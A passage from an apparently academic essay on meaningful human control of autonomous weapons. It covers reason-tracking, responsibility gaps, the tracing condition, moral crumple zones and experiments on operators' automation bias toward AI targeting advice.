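Software can give right answers without tracking the right thing. The standard example is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it as classifying new pictures "unfailingly", but in the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the program labelled the animal a wolf if there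 was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The researchers then showed ten of the program's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the program had called a husky in the snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. The researchers then showed the same pictures again, along with the parts that had driven each prediction. This time only three students trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

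Because the fault was deliberate, the experiment does not measure how often such faults arise by accident, but it shows why a high test score is not enough to establish that the program tracks wolves. The program would have got all ten right if every wolf in the test had stood in snow and every husky on grass. To track wolves, it must answer "wolf" when shown a wolf in many different settings, but not when shown a husky in those same settings.

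Suppose a drone's software was trained on photographs in which every military lorry stood under camouflage netting and no civilian lorry did. The software might learn to detect netting. It could do well at a test range and then attack a farmer's lorry parked under the nets that protect his fruit trees. The commander's reason for attacking was that the lorries were military, and the software would not be responding to that reason even when it hit military lorries.

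Whether a system tracks something also depends on what its users know. A fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much is good enough for a crew that knows about the error, but will mislead a new crew. An operator who knows that her software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can likewise correct for that mistake.

### How much responsiveness is enough

No sensor is right every time, so the condition needs a threshold. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, which means the mechanism must recognise reasons in many circumstances but need only lead the person to act on them in some. This standard is sensible for people, because someone who sees why he should not hit a stranger and does it anyway is still responsible. It would be a poor standard for a drone, because if the drone usually detected ambulances but spared only some of them, nobody would have chosen which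 ones. The machine's part of the mechanism therefore has to respond to reasons much more consistently than a person does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must choose a reasonable threshold of responsiveness for each purpose, and that it should be higher where more is at stake. For example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Jaster's definition of ability leaves the same kind of choice open for operators.

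An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose software detects children in 98 per cent of the cases where they are present. It would miss them in 20 of every 1,000 cases, which may be tolerable for a surveillance drone that reports to a person but not for a drone that attacks. If all 20 misses happened at dusk, the software might rarely detect children at dusk, and a commander who knew only the average might send the drone out then. This is why the words "demonstrably and verifiably" matter. Even a drone that tracks everything it should does not meet the condition if nobody has tested it in the relevant circumstances.

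### Whose reasons count

The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so a drone can be under meaningful human control without following its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as its designers or legislators. For example, a drone that would not attack a vehicle marked with a red cross, even if its operator ordered it to, would be following the legislators' reasons rather than the operator's.

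This helps explain who, if anyone, controls the weapon in the case of the woman at the light bulb. If an engineer had designed the bulb to light up only for lawful targets, the system as a whole would track some important moral reasons, although she would not. Any control over the weapon would probably belong to the engineer and the people who told him what to build.

Someone must still decide which reasons are relevant, and that is a moral question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who agree on tracking as a requirement can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not its driver's peculiar reading of them. For weapons, the law of armed conflict is the obvious source of relevant reasons, since states have already accepted it. But it is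 incomplete, because proportionality depends on how a commander weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, and two conscientious commanders may weigh them differently. Legislators would need to settle some of these questions before an inspector could use the tracking condition.

### Near and distant reasons

One person can also have several reasons at once. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ranking them by how closely they bear on the machine's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is a near reason. Her plan to get home safely is more distant, and society's traffic rules are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more general and come earlier, but the ranking depends only on their position relative to each other. If a rover on Mars turns about 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to turn it, that decision is still the nearest reason. When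 a drone has flown for hours without a radio link, the nearest human reason may date from before the launch.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main case is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot", which required the driver to stay ready to take over, hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have slowed down if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his near reasons. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car did not respond well enough to that. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and when he ignored its warnings to stay alert, it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. They conclude that a working brake did not give him meaningful control. By the same reasoning, a working abort button shows only that a drone would respond to one near reason, the operator's intention to stop it.

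Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule for conflicts, in which the system follows the nearest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. A drone would then obey its operator unless she ordered something that the law forbids. But the rule goes wrong when the more distant reason is the worse one. Suppose a general has ordered the destruction of every vehicle on a certain road, and the operator wants to spare a van because she has seen a family climb into it. Her reason is nearer and better, but the rule would favour the general's order unless the law, which is even more distant, overrode it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an example and accept that other policies could give more weight to near reasons. Distance is a good way to list the reasons that might matter, but it doesn't show which should take priority.

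### Two meanings of "reason"

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is a state of mind that moves someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. If you take an umbrella because you wrongly believe it will rain, you have a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

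The difference between motivating and normative reasons matters when a commander is mistaken. Suppose he believes that a lorry carries ammunition when it actually carries refugees. His motivating reason favours an attack, but the refugees' presence is a strong normative reason against it. Engineers who want a drone to track reasons need to know which kind it should track.

Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons a system must track are normative reasons, because guidance control makes no sense otherwise. A drug addict acts on her motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. People who tried to make the theory practical often wrote about tracking intentions and plans, which on his view are the wrong things to track.

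His solution raises a further problem under moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, on which everyone has the same normative reasons. If a fact counts against a strike, it does so for the designer, the commander and the operator alike. It then makes no sense to ask whose reasons the drone followed, so tracking cannot show who is responsible. One could reject such moral theories, or return to motivating reasons and lose the support of guidance control. Veluwenkamp prefers a tracking condition that requires only that a system respond to the relevant reasons and facts, leaving responsibility entirely to the tracing condition. This seems the best of the three options, because whether a drone would spare refugees does not depend on which moral theory is true.

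### Unlawful attacks under human control

Suppose a commander knows that a drone cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and sends it into a town anyway to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this attack is under meaningful human control. The drone responds to the reasons he has and detects what he wants it to detect, even though it does not respond to moral reasons he should have cared about. The attack is unlawful and deliberate, and he is to blame for it.

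It is odd that an unlawful attack can meet a standard that campaigners hoped would protect civilians, but there is a good argument for allowing this. If an attack counted as uncontrolled just because it was unlawful, a commander could cite the unlawfulness of his own order as evidence that he was not in control. A treaty requiring meaningful human control therefore could not replace the rules on distinction and proportionality and would have to apply alongside them.

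It fits badly with Veluwenkamp's reading, though. The presence of civilians is a reason not to attack, and the drone doesn't respond to it, so tracking appears to fail even though the commander is plainly responsible. One could reply that the commander is part of the mechanism. He could have recognised the reason to spare the town and kept the drone on the ground, so he and the drone together were responsive until the launch. But this makes the test too easy to pass. Someone who lays a landmine could also have decided against it, and it would be strange to say he controls the mine for all the years it lies in the ground.

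The theory uses one standard to judge both whether a commander is responsible and whether people control the drone during its flight, but it seems better to separate these questions. A commander's knowledge and intentions at launch may be enough to make him responsible. People control the drone in flight only if it still responds to relevant reasons after launch. A weapon can fail to meet this condition even when the person who launched it is fully to blame.

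### Applying the test to Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for a propane tank and exploded against a building before reaching it. Whether a drone meets the tracking condition depends on what it would have done if the facts or the planners' reasons had been different, so this one flight cannot show whether the drone met it. The collision alone proves little, since pilots also fly drones into buildings.

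Investigators could still learn a lot, because the code was readable and, according to Meduza, some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If enough of the software survives, experts could run it on new images and see how its output changes.

| What is unknown | What could settle it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software detects propane tanks or something that resembles them | Images of tanks in varied settings, and of water tanks and other similar objects | Whether it tracks the object that its planners wanted to hit |
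| Whether people near the target could change its behaviour | The categories in the code, and any instruction to turn away | Whether it could respond to the presence of civilians |
| What the planners knew and wanted | Orders, messages or testimony from the Russian side | Whose reasons it followed, if anyone's |
| How such drones behave near buildings | Test records and other wreckage | Whether the collision was bad luck or a known weakness |

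The second row may be the easiest to settle. If the code had no category for people and no other way to take account of them, then who was at the petrol station could not have changed the drone's behaviour after launch. With no radio link, nobody could have called it off either. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the drone would then fail the test whatever the planners intended.

On the original theory, whether the strike met the tracking condition could depend on their aims. If they believed that the station supplied the army, and would have cancelled the strike on learning that a student was standing there, the drone could not respond to that reason. If they wanted to burn a civilian petrol station and did not care who was nearby, the drone served their reasons fairly well until it hit the wall. The worse their intentions were, the more easily the strike would meet the condition. That may be acceptable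 for deciding whom to blame, but it is a bad way to decide whether armies should use such a drone. Veluwenkamp's reading is better for that purpose.

### Whether autonomy and control exclude each other

The ten levels of automation suggest that a person loses control as the machine gains autonomy, since each step up leaves the operator less to do. If so, an autonomous weapon cannot, by definition, be under meaningful human control.

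Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this because they distinguish how much a machine does by itself from whether its behaviour varies with human reasons. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates has little autonomy, but it will hit a school bus that has stopped there. A drone that could recognise the bus and turn away would have more autonomy and follow its commander's reasons better. Better automation would also have given the driver in the Tesla case more control over whether he got home alive.

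They accepted Roorda's point that control does not require a person to act close to the strike in space or time, but doubted that existing military procedures were enough to secure it. In 2018 they also agreed with critics such as Asaro and Sharkey that the robots of the time could not track the relevant reasons. On a changing battlefield, for instance, a machine would have to distinguish civilians from civilians who only appear to have joined the fighting. They concluded that a highly autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control, given technical and institutional advances and suitable limits on its use. Researchers have since applied the theory to cars, as in Suryana's Delft dissertation (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

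A critic can add that the more situations a machine must handle alone, the more of them its designers and commander will have failed to foresee. A human subordinate who meets something unexpected can ask himself what his orders were for. A drone can respond only to features that its sensors register and its software can use, and these may not reliably accompany the reasons that matter, just as snow did not reliably accompany wolves. So autonomy is compatible with control only where they do. That may be true of incoming rockets over the open sea, but it is much less likely to be true of people in a town.

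A commander's reasons can also change after launch. If the enemy surrenders an hour later, the commander has a decisive reason to stop, but a drone without a radio link can respond only if it can detect the surrender itself. This problem comes from the missing link, so a drone that flies to fixed coordinates without one has it too. But armies want autonomous drones largely because they work without a link, so in practice greater autonomy will often come with less control, even though a drone can be both autonomous and under human control.

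## Who can answer for what the drone does

If a drone without a radio link attacks the wrong people, nobody can stop it, and it may seem unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias observes that people normally settle who answers for a machine by looking at its manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This works because the manual, written or unwritten, lets the user predict what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use has no such manual. Suppose a Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer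 did not supply the experience that misled it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the worry to weapons. He imagined an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. For a drone that kills civilians, the argument goes as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
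3. The programmer could not control or foresee this attack, because an autonomous drone can make choices that she neither intended nor predicted.
4. The commander could not either, because his orders influenced the drone's choice of target but did not determine it.
5. The drone is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible for these deaths, and the army may not use the drone.

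An army could still blame the commander, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair. In his view, using such weapons therefore wrongs either the victims or the commander.

### Testing the premises

Sparrow defends the first premise by arguing that an attacker who takes no responsibility for killing people treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so one death that nobody is to blame for would not prove his point. The premise is reasonable when read this way.

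The premise that the programmer can't be held responsible is weaker. Sparrow agrees that she is to blame if she was negligent. If she warned the buyers that the drone sometimes attacks the wrong target, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it anyway, so someone still answers for the attack. Only the drone's unpredictability could leave no one responsible. Sparrow compares the programmer to parents, who do not answer for what their grown children do.

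That comparison suits software that keeps learning during a flight, but the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out that armies can prevent a weapon from learning during a mission. The reports about the Molniya don't suggest that it learned anything after take-off. Matthias would reply that nobody can read what even a fixed neural network has learned, so engineers have to infer it from tests. This is true, but tests can still show the programmer where the software tends to fail.

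Sparrow concedes that a commander who launches a merely unpredictable drone is responsible for what it does, just as a commander who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and answers for them. He says existing autonomous weapons are of this kind. His argument concerns future machines that have something like beliefs and values of their own and revise them as they go, so it does not show that there is a responsibility gap for the drones now flying in Ukraine.

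Sparrow compares those future machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison seems to work against his argument. A commander who sends children into battle may not be guilty of each killing as if he had fired the shot, but most people still blame him, and recruiting children is itself a war crime.

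*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that an autonomous system might make mistakes. But that alone isn't enough to blame the commander, since everyone who drives a car can foresee that something might go wrong. Blame also depends on how likely the mistake was, what was at stake, and what the commander did to find out.

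Criminal liability may require more than this. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable for certain crimes by their forces that they knew about or should have known about. But a drone cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a drone may act too fast for the commander to have any warning before the harm occurs. The paper therefore questions whether a commander who knows a drone's documented capabilities "should have known", in the legal sense, what it would do. If that is right, a commander could be morally to blame for a strike without being liable under Article 28. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state answer for such harms.

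The strongest premise is that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot could suffer, in such a way that people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. Responsibility may not depend on suffering, but a drone also fails Himma's requirement that a moral agent understand right and wrong.

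### Tracing a strike back to a person

The commander's case depends on whether people can answer now for something they set in motion earlier. They often can, and philosophers call it "tracing" when we follow responsibility back to the earlier act. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

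Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. Modern airliners have a collision avoidance system that steers them apart in an emergency. Pilots normally defer to it, but they may override it, such as when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden his. Suppose a pilot finds that his cockpit does not let him do what he must to avoid a collision. He can't fix this in time, but he is still responsible if he could have checked before the flight and did not.

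The pilot cannot check everything himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them fails him, that person may be responsible. Designers have to build the system so that a pilot can find out without undue difficulty what it allows him to do.

The tracing condition turns this into a requirement for human control. At least one person who designs, launches or operates the system must meet both of these demands:

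- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

The same person must meet both demands. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it mistakes fire engines for rocket launchers in poor light, but don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it because they assume that commanders will decide when it is safe. The commanders fully accept that they are responsible, but they have had too little training and think the drone can tell the two apart. No one both knows about the danger and accepts responsibility for preventing the attack, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

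Someone may still be to blame, however. Someone decided how much training the commanders would get, and someone else may have decided that the test results did not have to be shared outside the company. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call such people enablers. They argue that enablers can be indirectly to blame and that philosophers often overlook them.

A commander who received the test report and never opened it was still "in a position to understand" the drone, so the strike traces back to him. That is the right result for assigning blame. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, which requires that person to actually understand the drone.

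### Sharing responsibility

Drone killings usually involve a group of people, so looking for one person who meets both demands may seem misguided. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already solves Sparrow's problem by distributing responsibility. Miller explains how people can share responsibility.

In Miller's example, an analyst studies drone footage and judges that a man is burying a bomb. An operator fires because of that judgement and kills the man. Each does their part because they expect the other to do theirs, and both want the man killed only if he is laying a bomb. Miller holds that each is responsible for their own contribution and that they are jointly responsible for the death. The operator therefore can't excuse himself by saying he only fired. Software that replaced the analyst could not take over her share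 of the responsibility, because it cannot act for moral reasons.

Armies can also create responsibilities by attaching duties to roles. An army could require a named officer to confirm that the drone works in the conditions expected on the mission. This check might have prevented the attack on the fire engine. If a unit jointly causes a serious wrong, Miller would consider making the unit itself criminally liable, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates.

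This theory suits a drone crew better than a supply chain. The analyst and the operator share an aim, but an engineer who designed a computer module for civilian robots has no aim in common with whoever launched the Molniya. Miller says that designers and manufacturers who knew of a weapon's dangers are also partly responsible. That is plausible, but their responsibility seems to follow from what they knew, whether or not they were part of a joint action.

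In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) make a simpler proposal, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. This largely meets Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the person consented. It also gives the victims' relatives someone to turn to. But agreeing to answer for a harm does not make someone guilty of it. If a general accepts responsibility for a drone that engineers tested carefully, and it fails through bad luck, he may owe the relatives an explanation and compensation, but he has not done anything wrong.

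Miller's views on responsibility do not lead him to accept every weapon. He would prohibit those with the human out of the loop. Where a weapon with a human in the loop is good enough for the job, he thinks armies should use that. He would allow some weapons with a human on the loop, and describes three kinds of situation:

- People have enough time and information to judge each target and override the weapon if necessary.
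- So many attackers arrive together, such as a large force of enemy fighter aircraft, that nobody can judge each one. No civilians are in the area, and a person can stop the weapon before it starts or at any time afterwards.
- A single attacker arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed decision. Shooting it down may kill some civilians, but letting it through would kill many more.

Miller regards both the case of many attackers and the case of a single fast attacker as moral dilemmas, which may have different answers in different wars. If commanders decide to use the weapon, they are jointly responsible for the outcome.

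The single fast attacker is a problem for his position. The person with the override button is no better off than the operator with two seconds to veto a strike, so the button makes no difference to that attack. His theory of responsibility also doesn't explain why he would prohibit weapons without an override. He says that leaders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable, and this is equally true when nobody can override it. His ban therefore depends on the loss of control, not on a responsibility gap. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override, but jamming is an obvious reason, if not necessarily a good enough one.

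### Four kinds of gap

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility", which can mean being to blame, having to explain oneself, or having a duty to prevent something. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) therefore distinguishes four gaps. The examples in the table apply them to drones.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
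| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Programmers, trainers and a commander all took reasonable care, but the drone killed a family |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others why it happened | The operator knows that the screen showed "hostile" but not why |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A ministry says that the software belongs to a contractor and is secret |
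| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Programmers know about a fault but leave it to commanders to deal with |

Sparrow and Matthias were mostly concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies created gaps in culpability before artificial intelligence did, by spreading a decision over so many people that no one was clearly to blame. Software makes this worse because it is hard to predict and explain.

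Fixing one gap may leave the others open. Better on-screen explanations would help the operator say why she approved a strike, but they would not make a programmer feel responsible for it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a government could also hold all the evidence that international law requires to attribute an attack to the state without disclosing any of it to its citizens.

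### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are any responsibility gaps. They say that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody did wrong and there is no blame to assign, or some designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame.

*Artificial agents* goes further and argues that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. It defines such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign.

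This argument refutes the gap as they define it, but one can describe the gap without claiming that blame is fitting. Sparrow could consistently say that nobody is to blame for the deaths, and that this is why an army should not kill people in this way.

Their positive proposal, which is more useful, is that a machine has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, this means that it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A sober driver dazzled by the sun may kill a pedestrian just as a drunk driver may, but only the drunk driver was taking an unacceptable risk beforehand. Likewise, a drone that can't recognise civilians may have a control gap before it is deployed. The people who build and regulate it have a duty to close that gap, and others can criticise them for neglecting it even if nobody has died.

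Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is difficult in war, where the law allows attacks that are likely to kill some civilians. Even if a drone's risk is acceptable, the relatives of those it kills may want to know who decided to use it, which closing the control gap does not establish.

### Blaming the nearest operator

Matthias and Sparrow feared that nobody would take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the wrong person may take it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, a person may absorb the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. Naughton, in *Moral crumple zones*, adds the safety driver of an Uber self-driving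 car.

An operator with two seconds to veto a strike is in the same position. The log records that she was on duty and did not press the button, but probably not who decided that two seconds were enough. Sparrow raised a version of this problem when he asked whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft that his computer had labelled hostile.

The tracing condition should protect her, since it is met only if she could understand what the drone was able to do and others would be right to blame her. But an army could appear to meet it by having her sign a form after a day's training. Investigators would have to ask whether she could have recognised and prevented the mistake with the time and information she had. If not, responsibility traces back to whoever gave her the task. She may still be partly to blame, because like the pilot she should check whether her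 equipment lets her do her duty. If she knew that two seconds was too little time and told nobody, that was a failure, although a junior soldier may have had little chance of being heard.

### What someone must know before launch

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) quotes a general answer that the Geneva experts gave in 2018. They said the operator should know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law.

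Devitt adds that being right by luck is not enough. A soldier who takes a man for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him may be right, but the organisation treats fighters too. Similarly, a drone may normally identify targets using its camera, its operator and separate intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only the camera, it may still identify a target correctly, but Devitt thinks the evidence might no longer justify an attack and the drone may have to withdraw.

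Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider. The list includes how accurate the weapon is compared with human-operated weapons, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its supervisors are. He worries that this is a lot to ask of someone who already has too much to think about.

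A commander needs to know what other vehicles will be in the area as well as the software's error rate. Suppose a drone's software recognises every military lorry but also mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a military one. On a road near the front with 30 military lorries and ten civilian ones, only about one in 300 of the lorries it marks as military will be civilian. In a city with three military lorries and 300 civilian ones, the same software will mark about three of each, so about half of the lorries it marks will be civilian.

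Matthias thinks that statistics cannot settle who is responsible, because they cannot guarantee that the drone won't make a mistake in a particular case. But no weapon comes with such a guarantee. A commander who knows how often and where the drone goes wrong knows what risk he is imposing on other people, and he can be responsible for imposing it.

Suppose the commander sends this drone into the city. If he knows the figures and knows that people will rightly blame him for the result, he meets both parts of the tracing condition, and the deaths trace back to him even if the drone attacks a lorry he has never seen. If he knows only how well it did near the front and never asked about cities, he could still have found out. If the manufacturer faked the test results, the deaths trace back to the manufacturer. If engineers changed the software the night before and nobody tested it again, the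 commander's figures no longer apply to the drone he launched, and whether he is to blame depends on whether anyone told him about the change.

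## How automation changes operators' decisions

A commander who knows how often a drone's software makes mistakes may still send the drone, because he expects the operator to catch some of them. How many she catches depends partly on how working with the software affects her decisions. The best-known effect is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. An operator with this bias may act on wrong advice, or overlook something because the machine did not report it.

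### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people follow bad AI advice in a simulated drone campaign. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by refusing to fire at anyone.

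In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, though it did not actually process them. It agreed with participants in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not they were right. Participants never learned during the session which answers were correct.

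| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Final decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

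When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final decisions were less accurate than chance. Since it disagreed in only half the trials, the loss in accuracy over the whole session was about half the loss shown in the table.

The robot's appearance made little difference. The students followed a life-sized robot in the room no more often than a projection of it. Online, people changed their minds in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot, 69 per cent with a talking machine and 65 per cent with a machine that displayed its answers as text. A plain label on an operator's screen might therefore be almost as persuasive as a robot.

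Students who changed their answers had been less confident in them (49 out of 100) than students who kept theirs (66). When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. This added confidence could also mislead a commander who hears that the operator is now sure and takes her judgment as independent confirmation of the robot's.

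Following the robot was reasonable given what participants believed. The online group rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own 2.9, and someone who thinks an adviser is better at a task should usually defer to it. Their mistake was to base this belief on the robot's introduction. They could in principle have noticed that the robot agreed with them too rarely, but the shortfall was only about two trials, which hardly anyone would notice. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time and a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would agree in about eight trials out of 12 if their mistakes were independent, and this robot agreed in six. The experiment shows how easily people credit a machine with competence they cannot check, but not that they would keep trusting it after watching it fail.

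Holbrook and colleagues say they did not mean to model how armed forces identify targets. Their task tested memory for a symbol, and participants could not look again, whereas drone operators often can. But an operator who sees one image for two seconds is in much the same position as the participants.

### Knowing a little about artificial intelligence

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who understand the technology rely on it more sensibly. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from a few features of an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which was right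 or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

They also scored each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after the algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

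The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. A person who seldom changes her answer may be rejecting good advice. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, so most people had good reason to want help.

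Participants took some account of their own ability. Those who had failed every practice round changed their answers after the algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Time pressure may partly explain this, but the aircraft were also better hidden in those rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

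### Cadets at West Point

Most experiments on automation bias have used civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

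The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

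The cadets' caution is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. They were much better at the task than the civilians, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against 52 per cent, though the statistical model adjusts for this. They were also all American, mostly men, and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions in war, which could explain their caution, but nobody compared cadets before and after those lessons.

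Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. The number of rounds in their analysis roughly matches the total number of easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, so the 45 per cent seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

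People may treat moral advice from a machine differently from factual advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, reports that participants with a robot adviser often doubted its moral understanding, and that none mentioned following it blindly. But few people who follow a machine blindly would describe themselves that way. An operator could also reject software's advice on whether a strike is proportionate but still accept its identification of a vehicle as a tank, even though her own judgement of proportionality depends on that identification.

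### The feeling of having caused it

An operator who mostly approves what software proposes may also come to feel that she has little to do with the outcome. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. A person can have this feeling without being able to act, or lack it while acting. One indirect measure uses people's judgments of time, because they judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than the interval between a similar involuntary movement and the same effect.

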